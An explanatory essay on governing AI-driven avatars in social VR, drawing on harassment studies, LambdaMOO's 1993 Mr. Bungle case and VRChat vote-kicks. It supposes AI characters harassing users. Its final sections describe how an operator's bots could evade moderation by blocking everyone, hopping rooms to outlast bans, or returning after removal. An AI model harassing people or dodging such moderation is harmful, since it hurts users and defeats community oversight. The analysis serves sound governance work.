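# Governing AI-driven avatars in shared virtual worlds: what earlier virtual harassment teaches

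## Avatars, AI characters and what counts as harassment

A shared virtual world is a simulated place on a computer network where many people interact at once through avatars, the figures that represent them. People go there to talk, play, build things and watch events together. They also harass one another there, and they have argued over what to do about it since at least 1993, when the members of LambdaMOO, a text-only world, had to decide how to punish a user who had sexually assaulted other members' characters. Some virtual worlds now contain avatars whose words or movements come from a program. Most of the remedies that communities, companies and lawmakers have tried assume that a person controls the avatar and can be warned, voted out, banned or prosecuted. Whether those remedies still work when no person controls the avatar depends on who set the program up, what it can do and whom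 it reaches.

### From text worlds to headsets

The oldest shared worlds had no pictures. In a MUD (multi-user dungeon), users typed commands to move between rooms, speak and act, and everyone else in the room read the result as a line of text. Harassment occurred even in these text-only worlds. *Harassment in Social Virtual Reality* (Blackwell, Ellison and colleagues, 2019) recounts that men in MUDs searched the lists of active users for female-sounding names and made unwanted sexual advances to those users. Later worlds such as Second Life showed avatars in three dimensions on an ordinary screen.

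People enter social VR through a headset, speak aloud and gesture, and their avatars copy their movements in real time. The main applications today include VRChat, Rec Room and Meta's Horizon Worlds. *Facing the Illusion and Reality of Safety in Social VR* (2022) compares today's applications to the "collaborative virtual environments" that researchers studied in the late 1990s and early 2000s. *ELLMA-T* (Pan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports that VRChat had over 48,000 daily users and 8.8 million users in total.

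Researchers say the headset adds presence, the feeling of being in the virtual place, and embodiment, the feeling that the avatar's body is one's own. Embodiment grows stronger when the avatar moves with the user. The virtual-reality researcher Sofia Seinfeld told Scienceline that people protect a virtual body by reflex, as they would their own in the street. So virtual harassment, meaning unwanted words, gestures or simulated touching aimed at a person through their avatar, can be distressing even without physical contact.

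### Who controls an AI-driven avatar

An AI-driven avatar (or AI character) is an avatar whose speech or movement a program generates in real time. The term covers four different arrangements. For governance, the useful way to distinguish them is by who decides what the avatar does.

The simplest kind of character is the fixed-script bot, which plays back lines and movements its author prepared in advance. Tschanter, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Harassment in Social Virtual Reality*, built one for a laboratory study. Voice actors recorded its lines, and its gestures were recorded from a real person's movements. Such a bot can't respond to anything its author didn't foresee, but the author chose every word it says.

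A language-model NPC (non-player character) is a character that the creator of a virtual world places in it and connects to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The creator writes the instructions, and the model composes the character's lines on the spot. An early example is the robot bartender of the Quantum Bar in Neos VR, which Christina Kinne and the engineer Guillermo Valle Perez showed in 2023. Voices of VR's *Using GPT Chatbots to Bootstrap Social VR Spaces with "Quantum Bar" Demo* describes how Google's software turns the visitor's speech into text and GPT-3 supplies the answer. Kinne wanted chatbots to keep visitors company in near-empty worlds, so that larger gatherings might form. Horizon Worlds also has AI characters. The creator of the world can rewrite or remove such a character.

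An AI can also sign in through an ordinary user account. The platform, meaning the company or group that runs the world and can remove accounts, then counts it as another user, and it can enter worlds whose creators never asked for it. The operator, meaning the person or firm that sets up the avatar and keeps it running, controls it, but other users may find it hard to identify the operator.

Finally, a person can sign in as usual and hand the avatar to an AI for a while. Acquaintances who recognise the avatar would naturally assume its owner is there. Merz, Krome and colleagues at the University of Würzburg tested a partial version of this in the laboratory, where 39 participants talked with a partner who was working for the researchers. The partner's avatar either idled, made gestures that software generated in real time to accompany speech, or reproduced the partner's actual movements.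 The type of animation made no significant difference to the quality of the conversation or to how participants perceived the partner, and many reported attending more to what the partner said than to how the avatar moved. A sample of 39 could easily miss a modest difference, and the software supplied only gestures. Still, it would be unwise to rely on bystanders noticing from the movements alone that a program has taken over.

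### ELLMA-T and Celeste AI

Two characters in VRChat show how an AI on a user account works in practice. Pan and colleagues built ELLMA-T, an English tutor, to see whether a language model could give learners conversation practice in lifelike settings such as a café or a supermarket. Every exchange runs through the same loop:

1. The learner speaks into the headset's microphone. Software detects the speech and treats two seconds of silence as the end of the turn.
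2. Whisper, a speech-recognition program from OpenAI, turns the recording into text.
3. The language model GPT-4 writes a reply. It works from instructions that the designers wrote, plus a stored history of the conversation.
4. A text-to-speech service turns the reply into audio in a synthetic voice.
5. The model looks for words that reveal the learner's emotion, and the system selects matching facial expressions and gestures. It passes them to the avatar through OSC, an interface by which outside programs can control a VRChat avatar.

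The designers first put the whole lesson into one set of instructions, but GPT-4 mixed up the order of the steps, did not reliably detect when a task was over and sometimes restarted one at random. They then split the lesson into small tasks with separate instructions and set the order themselves. This is relevant to responsibility for such characters because the designers decided how much freedom the model had in generating their sentences.

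Twelve international graduate students each spent fifteen minutes with ELLMA-T, while a researcher supervised the agent remotely, and then gave an interview. Several compared it to a human tutor. One said it was like talking to someone in person, "so it's not an AI for me right now", while another found its feedback robotic. The system also didn't distinguish between refusing to answer and being unable to. A participant who didn't want to follow the instructions stayed silent during the language test, and the system placed her at A1, the lowest level on the European scale, though she thought she was at C1 or C2, the top two.

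Unlike ELLMA-T, which met willing volunteers under supervision, Celeste AI meets the public. According to its operator's page, it has been in VRChat since about 15 December 2022 and began as a "prop bot", an account that added objects to virtual worlds. Visitors send a friend request and wait until the operator hosts it publicly. The operator tells them to stand in front of it, speak clearly and not talk over one another, because the program cannot tell speakers apart. A spoken "reset" command clears its current memory.

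The operator has also written rules for visitors. Anyone who crashes the service is immediately blocked or removed from the room. Trying to "break the bot" can lead the bot to mute the visitor, and the operator may ban anyone whose behavior they judge harmful or disruptive. The operator asks people who dislike AI to block the bot and do nothing more. Blocking the operator's own account but not the bot's is grounds for removal, since the operator finds it suspicious. The operator also reminds visitors that the character isn't human and that its words don't always reflect its creator's views. This disclaimer matters most here, because the operator claims wide authority over how people treat the character while partly distancing themselves from how it treats people.

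### Three directions of harm

The obvious worry is that an AI character will harass a person, for example by insulting them, making sexual remarks, following them around or standing too close. An operator might intend this, but it could also happen by accident if the system mishears a sentence, chooses an inappropriate reply or matches a gesture to the wrong emotion.

People also mistreat AI characters, and Celeste AI's rules suggest that its operator has seen plenty of it. The definition of virtual harassment above concerns only people, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the character itself can be harmed. But the mistreatment also affects people. The operator complains, on the same page as the rules, of wasted time and unnecessary stress, and other visitors have to watch or have their conversations cut off. A finding about ELLMA-T may help explain why people mistreat AI characters.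 All twelve students found the agent approachable, and one explained that with a human, unlike a machine, you might hurt someone's feelings. Not having that worry is a relief for a shy learner, and it plausibly also makes it easier to be cruel, though the study didn't look into this.

The third direction is from one person to another through an AI character. A user could coax a character into abusing someone else in the room, an operator could send a bot after a particular target, or someone could let a program control their avatar and later blame the program. If a program cannot tell speakers apart, as with Celeste AI, one visitor's provocation could affect its reply to the next. These cases are the hardest to sort out afterwards because the person who caused the harm, the account that delivered it and the operator who made it possible may be three different parties.

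### Why it reaches the person behind the avatar

Blackwell and colleagues gave an early account of what it is like to be harassed in social VR. They worked for Oculus, Facebook's headset company, and in August 2018 they interviewed 25 American users by telephone, for 72 minutes on average. Participants described verbal harassment (insults, slurs, sexual language), physical harassment (simulated touching, standing too close, blocking someone's way) and environmental harassment (showing graphic content on a shared screen, throwing virtual objects). Many said embodiment and presence made the harassment worse. One felt anxious when a group of avatars crowded him, even though he knew it was virtual. Others found live voice harder to bear than text, which a user can filter, delete or read later.

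Of the 25 participants, 18 had experienced something the researchers would class as harassment and 23 had witnessed it. These figures don't show how common harassment is, because the team recruited people who had already reported an uncomfortable experience. In the recruitment survey, which is a slightly better guide, 91 of 422 eligible respondents (22%) reported such an experience. The sample included only two women, a serious gap given that women are harassed most. Some participants also thought that presence can discourage harassment, since it is harder to be callous to a figure that stands in front of you and moves like a person.

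Tschanter and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the effect of harassment, which interviews can't separate from everything else about the people who remember it. The participant, in a full-body avatar, builds block structures from templates while another "user" is in the room. In one condition this other user behaves neutrally. In the other it complains mildly, then insults the participant, throws an object, knocks over the building, and finally steps in close and blocks the view. The scenario takes about five minutes. Experts on social VR and bullying checked it for realism, and the team excluded people with a history of severe harassment or trauma. Measures included a heart-rate strap, an interview, and questionnaires on mood, self-esteem and the sense of embodiment. The 2025 plan also varied, in both conditions, whether avatars resembled the participant.

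*How Harassment Shapes Self-Perception and Well-Being in Social VR* (2026) compared neutral and harassing conditions with 52 participants. Participants found the harasser significantly more negative, annoying and disturbing than the neutral peer. But the harassment had no significant effect on emotional state, self-esteem or physiological arousal, contrary to what earlier interview studies would suggest. It did affect how participants related to their avatars. Harassed participants reported a stronger sense that their body had changed, attributed more of their own attitudes and emotions to the avatar, and backed away when the harasser invaded their space. They also more often wanted to be anonymous in public virtual spaces, while the neutral group preferred personalised avatars.

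The null results don't rule out serious harm from harassment. Fifty-two people in two groups can reveal only fairly large effects, the encounter was short, and the people most likely to suffer had been screened out for good ethical reasons. Other work does suggest harm. ISPR Presence News' *Men embodying women in VR report strong emotional reactions to verbal harassment* (2026) describes a University of Bologna study in which men took on a woman's avatar. *Beyond Harassment* (2026), a survey of 67 disabled users of social VR, identified 19 types of harm in five categories, far more than a mood questionnaire could measure.

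The harasser in the Würzburg experiment was a bot running a fixed script, and participants stepped back from it, joked with it and retaliated against it. The experiment shows that an avatar can produce these reactions with no live person controlling it. It doesn't show how people react when they know this, because the researchers presented the bot as another user and explained the script only afterwards.

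### Why people disagree about what counts

When Blackwell and colleagues asked directly, very few participants said they had been harassed, and some who had just described being grabbed or abused did not say so. Some had grown up with online games and no longer noticed insults. Others rated behavior on their own scales; one man put remarks about somebody's mother at zero and blocked people at about seven. Many also excused newcomers who broke a norm without knowing it and saved their anger for those who meant harm.

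The disabled users in *Safety vs. Social Image* (2026) found it hard to tell a joke from harassment when the other avatar was far away, and all of them said that the doubt began to clear once it came close. But closeness was uncomfortable even without hostile intent, partly because avatars, unlike physical bodies, can pass into each other. *Avatar Appearance and Behavior of Potential Harassers Affect Users' Perceptions* (2024) reports that the other party's appearance also matters, and an AI character's appearance is chosen by an operator.

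Researchers haven't agreed on categories either. Blackwell and colleagues reported their interviews in two papers that classify the same behaviour differently. The longer paper treats throwing objects as environmental harassment and a sexual gesture as physical. The shorter one, *Harassment in Social VR*, treats throwing objects as physical and the gesture as "spatial". In *Classifying Harms in Social VR*, Gerritse, Folpmers and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed the research to make the categories more consistent. They kept verbal, physical and environmental behaviour and added three categories, based on systems, gestures and space. They also sorted behaviour by whether one person targets one other person or many. That should make studies easier to compare and rules easier to write. However, a single operator who surrounds one user with several bots would be hard to classify, because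 the target faces a crowd controlled by one person.

The most common rule of thumb in the 2018 interviews was that behaviour becomes harassment when it continues after someone has asked for it to stop. This works fairly well between people, but an AI character can stop only if the program transcribes the request correctly, connects it with the right person and keeps it in memory. Celeste AI cannot tell its visitors apart and loses its current memory on command. Such a character could continue after a clear refusal without anyone intending it to. That would be harassment under the participants' rule, but it might not be under the allowance they made for clueless newcomers.

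## LambdaMOO, 1993: a community tries and punishes an offender

Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox in Palo Alto, California, created LambdaMOO in October 1990. It was a MUD laid out as a large house and ran as a database on a Xerox computer. Every room, object and character was a small program, and users could write new ones almost at will. By 1993 LambdaMOO had more than a thousand residents, and some of the objects they had made could act on other people's characters.

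The journalist Julian Dibbell, himself a resident, described what happened with one such object in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993). He wasn't there for the attack and was a confused newcomer at the meeting that followed, so much of his account relies on the residents' public messages and later conversations. He also warned readers that he was probably too immersed in LambdaMOO to be an ideal guide.

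### The voodoo doll

Ordinarily only a character's owner could make it act. A program called a voodoo doll let its user write a sentence about somebody else's character, and the database showed the sentence to the room as though that character had acted. Residents mostly found the dolls amusing.

At about ten o'clock on a Monday night in March 1993, a character called Mr. Bungle, a dirty clown, began using a voodoo doll in the living room, which was nearly always crowded. He wrote sentences in which legba, a trickster spirit of no definite gender, performed sexual acts on him. Someone soon threw him out of the room, but the doll worked at any distance, so he carried on from his private quarters. He then wrote that a second character, Starsinger, had sex with several of the others present and injured herself. The women who owned the two characters, one in Seattle and one in Pennsylvania, could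 curse him, and legba did, but they couldn't stop their characters from appearing to obey.

The attack ended when someone fetched Zippy, a long-standing resident who owned a gun that shut its target in a cage the doll didn't work through. But another resident, Jander, heard Bungle calling for help and soon let him out, unaware of the attack.

Bungle's owner was a young man at a New York University computer. He had touched nobody, and Dibbell pointed out that no court had ever defined rape to include anything like this. Yet legba's owner told Dibbell months later that she had cried while writing her first public message about the incident.

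### Three days of argument

Two evenings after the attack, legba asked the community to toad Mr. Bungle. The term came from older game worlds, where an administrator could humiliate a player by turning them into a toad. On LambdaMOO, toading deleted both the character and the account. Within 24 hours, as many as fifty residents had supported the request and about a dozen had firmly opposed it.

Only the administrators, called wizards, could issue the command. But on 9 December 1992 Curtis, under his character's name, Haakon, had announced that the wizards would no longer settle quarrels and would act only as technicians, carrying out what the community decided. The community had no way to make decisions, so the argument about one man widened to the question of who could punish anybody.

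Dibbell sorted the residents into four camps. Legalists thought that nobody could properly toad Bungle because no rule forbade what he had done, and they wanted rules and perhaps courts and prisons. Royalists wanted the wizards to govern again. Technolibertarians, as he called them, regarded people like Bungle as unavoidable, like noise on a telephone line, and thought that users should protect themselves with software such as the @gag command, which blocked a chosen character's text from one's own screen. But in a public room, a gag would have hidden the text from legba's owner while everyone else went on reading it. It also couldn't block the lines that arrived before she could type the command, and many of the women were tired of being told that it was up to them to type it.

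The anarchists were in the most awkward position because they disliked punishment on principle, but legba, one of their most vocal members, wanted Bungle gone. They argued that toading was closer to banishment than to execution, and that a community could rightly shun someone if it built a consensus first.

About thirty characters met on the evening of the third day, in a room belonging to a resident called evangeline. They considered whether Bungle's university could discipline him for sexual harassment, or whether California could prosecute him under its laws on obscene phone calls, but showed little enthusiasm for either. They wanted to deal with the offence in LambdaMOO, where he had committed it. When one participant suggested that it might be better to release violent tendencies in a virtual world than in the real one, the others berated him until he apologised.

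Then Bungle turned up, and people at the meeting asked him why he had done it. After some thought, he described it as a psychological exercise, "purely a sequence of events with no consequence on my RL [real-life] existence." His later remarks mixed remorse with sarcasm, and some people thought he might be sorry enough to be allowed to stay. By 9:45 most people had left, and the group had decided nothing.

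A few minutes later, a wizard called JoeFeedback, who had said little all evening, privately toaded Bungle after telling the few people still in the room that he had to go. He took the offence seriously and disliked the idea of a return to rule by wizards, but the community had no procedure for instructing him. Bungle had had a hearing of sorts and a chance to speak, and many people supported removing him. But nobody had voted, and JoeFeedback both decided on the sentence and carried it out.

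Within days a new character named Dr. Jest arrived. He often stuffed other residents into a jar that contained a tiny model of Mr. Bungle, and people concluded that Bungle's owner had returned under a new name. He had needed only a new Internet account, because the registration program then treated him as a new user. Hardly any residents were surprised, since they had said all along that the punishment would be as symbolic as the crime.

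For a while the symbol seemed to have some effect. Dibbell found Dr. Jest less aggressive than Bungle and thought the man had changed, though this is one observer's impression of one offender. Any change may not have lasted. *help manners* (Stivale, 1997), an essay by a resident who studied LambdaMOO's politics, reports that Dr. Jest began a campaign of abuse after Dibbell's article appeared in December 1993, including homophobic remarks aimed at one resident. By then LambdaMOO had a formal complaints procedure. The targeted resident used it, and the case ended in a second toading, although Dr. Jest refused to recognise the process.

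### Petitions, ballots and arbitration

Curtis had been away on business during the Bungle affair. When he came back he spent most of a day reading the arguments and then announced that he would build a system of petitions and binding ballots. Some anarchists grumbled that he was imposing democracy by decree. The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin examined the system in the essay *Virtual(ly) Law*, which Ludlow (2001), in *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias*, reprinted with an epilogue. A proposal went through four stages:

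1. Any resident whose character was at least thirty days old could write a petition for a change that required a wizard's powers. Each petition had its own public mailing list for discussion.
2. Once ten people had signed, the author could submit it to the wizards. They checked that it was a suitable subject, precise enough to carry out, technically possible, safe for the database and compatible with real-world law. The rules forbade them to reject a petition because they disliked it.
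3. The petition then needed signatures equal to 5% of the average number of votes in all ballots, or it expired.
4. The residents voted for two weeks. A proposal passed if it won at least two votes in favour for every vote against, and the wizards then put it into effect.

By February 1996 voters had approved 44 ballots. One let experienced residents eject a disruptive guest for an hour. Another let people ban characters they disliked from their rooms and objects. A third added a paragraph to "help manners", the official guide to conduct, warning that the community did not tolerate sexual harassment and that a single act might lead to permanent expulsion. This was an improvement, since there had been no explicit rule before Bungle. But residents kept arguing over whether the paragraph was law or advice, and no one had the authority to settle the question.

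The first ballot set up arbitration. A resident could open a dispute against one other character but had to show an actual injury, which arbitrators interpreted broadly. The two sides agreed on an arbitrator, or were assigned one at random, from volunteers who had been members for at least four months. The arbitrator heard both sides, often posted a proposed penalty to a public mailing list for reactions, and then posted a decision. The other arbitrators could overturn it by majority, with at least five votes. Penalties ranged from a smaller storage allowance or community service to toading. Decisions bound only the two parties, could not order anything outside LambdaMOO, and set no precedent.

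Many disputes were harmless. One resident complained that another had left her helicopter pad, made of Swiss cheese, off a list of landing places. The wizards themselves brought a complaint against a man who had created and destroyed hundreds of objects to get one numbered 93939, and he temporarily lost some of his programming powers as a result.

Harassment disputes were harder to settle. In *Abraxas v. lucifuge2*, the accused had used commands that moved other characters against their will to places such as "Hell", and the player behind him had already been punished for similar behaviour under other names. Some residents said that people could gag him or refuse his commands. Others replied that a gagged character could still humiliate someone in front of her friends. The arbitrator first proposed revealing information about the player's real-life connection but, after objections, restricted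 his powers for two months instead. The same person was permanently expelled after a later case involving the character lucifuge.

The voters also failed to agree on a definition of virtual rape. One ballot recommended toading as the punishment and tried to separate acts from speech. A line that described a character doing something counted as an act, while a quoted remark generally did not. The ballot received 541 votes in favour and 379 against, well short of the two-to-one majority it needed to pass. Stivale voted against it because he thought it didn't distinguish abuse from play clearly enough. A ballot to protect free speech from disputes over content alone also failed, by 337 votes to 269.

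A case from 1994 shows how badly arbitration could go wrong. A character called gru brought a dispute against one called SamIAm. Stivale says gru was acting for people who stayed anonymous. The arbitrator kept the charges secret because they were sensitive. While the case was still open, one complainant wrote to the administrator of the computer system where SamIAm's owner worked, and the owner had to promise to stay off such sites. SamIAm was then suspended for six months in his absence. The details are doubtful, because Stivale was on close terms with the accused and a wizard has denied that gru stood in for anyone. But Stivale notes that the arbitrator never published any specific charges, which is a serious defect in a system whose main merit was its openness.

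The following January a character called Tchinek, who claimed to be several people, found an easier way to undermine the system. Arbitrators could not hear a case involving anyone they had previously been in a dispute with. Tchinek therefore opened a dispute against every arbitrator and then withdrew them all, which for a short time left nobody eligible to judge him. The wizards patched the loophole. In April 1995, two years after Dr. Jest's arrival, the voters finally approved a rule that penalized the person behind a character. If one character was suspended, every other character with the same owner was suspended too, and the owner couldn't come back as a guest.

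### Why the wizards took power back

On 16 May 1996 the wizards announced that they were "reintroducing wizardly fiat". The announcement, which Stivale reprints in full, gives two main reasons. The first is that the division between technical and social decisions had never worked, because almost any change to the program affected how people lived there. The second is that residents harassed the wizards whenever they seemed to cross that line, and in three and a half years no mechanism had stopped disruptive people from making the wizards' work intolerable. The wizards kept petitions and arbitration but reserved the right to veto the results.

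They also refused in advance to hand their powers to elected wizards whom Curtis didn't trust, or to a machine that would execute administrative commands without human intervention. They wrote that LambdaMOO ran on one computer and that somebody was legally responsible for it.

The residents approved the change by 321 votes to 111, with 272 abstentions. Some thought the vote was pointless because the wizards had the final say, and Mnookin attributes the acceptance partly to this belief and partly to exhaustion. One faction had wanted a stronger legal system, including a supreme court. Another had wanted hardly any law, and one of its proposals would have let people settle disputes by hitting each other with plastic bats. Neither side could win two-thirds of the votes, and hardly anybody liked the existing arbitration system. Disputes became less frequent after the announcement, and residents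 remarked that they could now ask a sympathetic wizard to step in. Most voters still wanted to keep LambdaMOO, and in March 1997 a proposal to shut it down lost by 1,406 votes to 95.

The toading gave the victims public acknowledgement that someone had wronged them, and later rules put the norm in writing. But the community was much worse at keeping anyone out, and every attempt at fair procedure took so much time and goodwill that most people eventually preferred to let the server's owners decide.

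### Punishing a program

The offenders in all these cases were people, so any lesson about AI characters is an inference from how the procedures worked. Toading was meant to serve several functions, and some of them apply to AI characters better than others.

Acknowledgement carries over fairly well to AI characters. It mattered to legba that the community called the act an offence and removed the character responsible, whether or not Bungle understood this. Someone harassed by an AI character could get the same acknowledgement from a platform that investigated and removed the character. But legba was also accusing a person. She had written that he hurt them both, and the man she meant could have chosen otherwise. A verdict against the AI character alone may never reach anyone who could have chosen otherwise.

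Shame and deterrence mostly don't carry over to AI-driven avatars. When the residents asked Bungle for his reasons, his answer persuaded many of them that he couldn't be reasoned with, while his later remorse nearly won him a reprieve. A language model would also produce an answer, and possibly a very good apology, but that reply would be a poor guide to why the model generated the earlier lines or what the character would do next week.

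An AI-driven character may respond to warnings, and one with a memory might act differently after a suspension is recorded there. But the warning has to be in the model's input, and the operator usually decides what goes there. If a sentence about the risk of removal makes the character more careful, adding it is a useful repair that the operator can make on the first day, before anyone is harmed and without a trial.

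Removal is weaker still against an AI character. Toading worked, to the extent that it did, because the character existed only in LambdaMOO's database. Mr. Bungle's description and attributes disappeared with the account, and his owner had to create a new character, Dr. Jest. The instructions and stored conversations that make up an AI character can sit on its operator's computer, where the platform can't delete them. An operator who loses the account can open another and load the same files, restoring the character in every respect except the name.

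The residents recognised Dr. Jest because he more or less told them who he was. Recognising AI characters by their style would be unreliable. An operator can change a character's voice, name and figure in a few minutes. Two unrelated operators who use the same language model may also have characters that sound alike, so people could accuse the wrong operator.

These problems get worse when one operator runs many characters. Under the arbitration rules, a resident could open a dispute against only one character and could not have two disputes open at once. Somebody facing ten bots would have had to bring ten cases one after another, with no precedent to speed up the later ones. Meanwhile, the operator could have replaced each bot as it was removed. Tchinek disabled the entire panel of arbitrators with a round of filings that a program could repeat every hour.

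One operator with enough accounts could also swing a ballot. The failed proposal on virtual rape would have passed with 217 more votes in favour, and the thirty-day minimum account age would only have delayed such an operator. The same worry applies to any system in which the people present vote on removing someone, as VRChat's users do.

### The person behind the program

The voodoo doll was a program that produced the offending lines, and in Dibbell's account everyone took for granted that the man who typed into it was to blame. The ballot on virtual rape would have written this into the rules, since its definition covered acts by a character or by "an object controlled by a character". If an AI character is an object that somebody controls, the residents had already worked out the main answer, which is that its user is responsible.

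Punishing the operator restores most of what is lost when only the program is punished. An operator can feel shame, can weigh a ban against the fun of running an abusive bot, and can lose something that takes effort to replace. The rule of April 1995 shows how to deal with copies. If the penalty falls on the owner and covers every character the owner controls, a new name doesn't help, as long as the platform can identify the owner. That is hard to do, since LambdaMOO required a working e-mail address from each new resident and Bungle's owner still got round the check with a new Internet account. Some platforms now try to address this problem with rules that tie bots to their operators.

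The comparison with the doll fits best when the operator has decided what the character will do, as with a fixed script or a language model instructed to pester a particular person. It also fits a visitor who coaxes someone else's character into insulting a bystander, because he is using the character much as Bungle used the doll. It shouldn't matter that he doesn't own it.

It holds less well when nobody wanted the result. Bungle's owner wrote every sentence himself, so his intention was clear. A language model generates its own lines, and an operator may be as surprised as anyone by an obscene one. The LambdaMOO cases don't settle how much blame the operator then deserves. The closest parallel is the argument over lucifuge2, in which some residents blamed whoever had written the commands for moving people about, since those commands had no apparent use except to annoy. On that view, an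 operator who releases a character into a room full of strangers is responsible for whatever it does there. This gives operators the strongest reason to be careful, and they gain nothing by avoiding complaints in order to plead ignorance. It would also be hard on hobbyists, and it could let a visitor who provoked the character get off lightly.

A more moderate rule would depend on what the operator did after hearing of the problem. "Help manners" advised people to begin by asking the other person to stop. If that request also goes to the operator, a platform can reasonably punish an operator who then chooses to leave the character running unchanged. The operator would have to repair the character after the first unforeseen line and would be banned after the tenth. This seems the better rule for small operators, though it offers little to the person who had to hear the first line, and it works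 only if the operator can be reached quickly. Bungle's victims waited three days for a decision even though everyone could find him.

The doll also shows a danger in automatically blaming an avatar's owner. The lines about Starsinger appeared under her name, so a rule holding owners responsible for everything their avatars did would have convicted her. Readers knew she was not responsible because the lines described her as acting against her will and Bungle kept announcing his laughter. A careful abuser would leave such clues out. Someone who hands their avatar to an AI should answer for what it does, but someone whose avatar another person's program has taken over should not. The two cases look identical to other users. Telling them apart requires a record of which program produced each line and which account started the program.

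Finally, the penalty has to reach the operator, and LambdaMOO's arbitrators could not order anything outside LambdaMOO. They could have restricted an AI character's powers there, but they could not have required anyone to rewrite its instructions. The SamIAm case shows the risk of pursuing an operator informally. After a complainant wrote to the man's workplace, he lost access to every such site before anyone had ruled on the charges, so his later suspension hardly mattered.

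## VRChat: removing people by vote

People in a VRChat room can vote to remove someone during a quarrel, whereas a ballot in LambdaMOO ran for two weeks. This feature, called a vote-kick, has existed since at least December 2017, when an update made vote-kicks "sticky" for the room where they happened.

### Who votes and what counts as a majority

A VRChat world can run in many copies at once, called instances, each with its own visitors. A vote-kick applies to one instance. To start a vote, a user selects someone's avatar, or their name in the list of people present, and chooses the vote-kick option. *Democratic Moderation* (Chen, Wu and Jacucci, 2025) reports that any user can do this without giving a reason.

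VRChat Wiki's *Trust and Safety* sets out the official rules as of December 2026. In a vote to remove someone, everyone in the room ranked New User or above gets a yes/no prompt. If a majority of the users in the room vote yes, VRChat disconnects the target, who can't rejoin that room for an hour. Ignoring the prompt therefore has the same effect as voting no. The wiki doesn't specify whether Visitors, the newest accounts, count towards the total even though they don't get the prompt.

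The owner of a room can remove a user without a vote, and so can the moderators of a group that hosts one. A group can also ban somebody from all its future rooms. Deantwo writes in *Remove World Creator Moderation Powers*, a request on VRChat's feedback board, that the creator of a world has similar powers in the rooms that run it and can see who started a vote-kick.

VRChat gives established accounts more standing through trust ranks. An account starts as a Visitor and can rise to New User, User, Known User and Trusted User. VRChat Wiki's *Trust Rank* lists exploring, making friends and creating content as the best ways to rise. Idling in a room, befriending people in bulk and harassing others don't help. VRChat keeps the formula secret so that people can't exploit it. A paid subscription can also raise an account's rank, but only once.

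At the New User rank, people can vote on removing others and upload avatars and worlds. At the next rank, User, they can also report others to VRChat's moderators. The published rules give no extra weight to the votes of higher ranks. Rank mostly affects how much of a stranger other users see and hear, since each user can choose, for each rank, whether to receive people's voices, avatars and sound effects. VRChat also has a Nuisance rank for users who have caused trouble, and by default it mutes them and hides their avatars.

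### What people use the vote for

Chen and colleagues studied discussions of vote-kicks on r/VRChat, the largest VRChat forum on Reddit. They searched for "vote" and "kick" and found 259 threads with 4,817 comments. After removing duplicates and irrelevant posts, they kept 103 threads and 2,256 comments from 2018 to 2024. Two researchers coded the discussions and grouped the codes into themes. This method is good for identifying the kinds of things that happen, but not how often they happen, and people are probably more likely to post about an unfair removal than a routine one.

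Many votes were about conduct that most people would want to stop. In one case a stranger walked in shouting offensive language and playing sound effects, and the group promptly voted him out. People also voted against users with gory or highly sexualised avatars, or with names that broke VRChat's guidelines. Other votes enforced the customs of a particular room. A puzzle world based on the video game *Persona 5* gives visitors an anime avatar, and when one user changed back to a favourite avatar, the others started a vote.

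Harassers also use the same button. One user muted somebody who was playing very loud music. That person came over making throat-cutting gestures, and a few minutes later more than half the room had voted to remove the user who had muted them. Others described people starting votes for fun. Existing prejudice also becomes much more serious when people can use a vote to remove somebody from the room. Chen and colleagues also found votes against newcomers, furries (people who use animal characters as avatars) and people with a particular headset, as well as votes based on race or gender.

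Voters are often careless. One admitted to clicking yes because it was the easiest way to dismiss the prompt, even if the target might be a victim of bullying. Some assume that anyone who starts a vote has a good reason, while others assume the opposite and always vote no. In a large world, people upstairs may not know what happened downstairs. Votes against real offenders also fail because half the room is idle, and the person who started the vote may then be abused.

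### The case for voting

The best argument for the vote-kick is its speed, since a moderator may arrive after the harm is over. It also removes the offender for everybody, whereas blocking, like LambdaMOO's @gag command, protects only the person who uses it.

Some users also valued that a person who is voted out knows the others wanted them gone, whereas a blocked user normally can't tell they've been blocked. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may accept a collective decision more readily than a ruling from a moderator they never see. Voters also learn what the group won't tolerate. People in the room may know things an outsider doesn't, such as whether two friends always insult each other like that. This argument is strongest in a small room where everyone saw the incident.

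Game makers disagree about whether these benefits are worth the abuse. Owlchemy Labs' *Built Together* announced a vote-kick for its VR game *Dimensional Double Shift* after months of requests for better tools against disruptive players. The makers of the shooter *Rainbow Six Siege* removed vote-kicking from one mode because players abused it so much, according to patch notes on All Patch Notes.

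Chen and colleagues want to keep the vote but improve it. They propose that a room need fewer votes to remove a repeat offender and more to remove somebody with a clean record. Votes could count for more if they come from users with a good history, or from members of groups that harassers often target. VRChat could restrict voting to people near the incident, remind users of the rules when they start a vote, and require a short explanation and perhaps a brief discussion. It could also let voters answer "I don't know" and leave them out of the count, so that if one of eight voters chose it, the other seven would decide. Software could look for patterns of misuse, such as somebody repeatedly targeting new users, and report them to moderators.

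According to Meta's *Use Poll to Remove in Worlds*, the person who starts a poll to remove someone in Horizon Worlds selects a reason, and voters can agree, disagree or ignore the poll.

### Voting out an AI character

A room can vote out an AI character if the character uses an ordinary account, as ELLMA-T and Celeste AI do. Voters don't need to know whether a program is speaking, and the vote works even if the program can't understand a request to stop. This makes the vote-kick more dependable than the shame and argument that LambdaMOO's residents tried on Mr. Bungle.

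Visitors can't vote out a character that the world's creator has built into it, because the character isn't a user and has no profile from which to start a vote. They can leave or ask the creator to change it. If somebody has handed their own avatar to an AI, the vote removes the account, so the owner is also shut out of that room for an hour. That seems fair, since the owner chose to let the program speak for them.

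Players may also be able to avoid a kick vote by blocking everyone in the room. In *Propose improvements or changes to the kick vote specifications*, a user called つばめん reported that nobody could start a vote against a cheater who had done this and who blocked each newcomer on arrival. The user warned that several people could take over a room this way. If VRChat hasn't fixed the problem, a program could do the blocking automatically. Because blocking makes two users invisible to each other, it would work poorly for a character meant to insult people face to face, but well for one meant to sabotage a game.

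A vote protects only the people in that room. The removed account can immediately enter another room of the same world, where the group gets no warning of the vote. A person might find repeated removal unpleasant or miss the friends who stayed behind, but an operator could program a character to move to another room each time. If every room took ten minutes to vote it out, the character could cycle through seven rooms without waiting, because its one-hour ban from the first room would end when it is voted out of the seventh.

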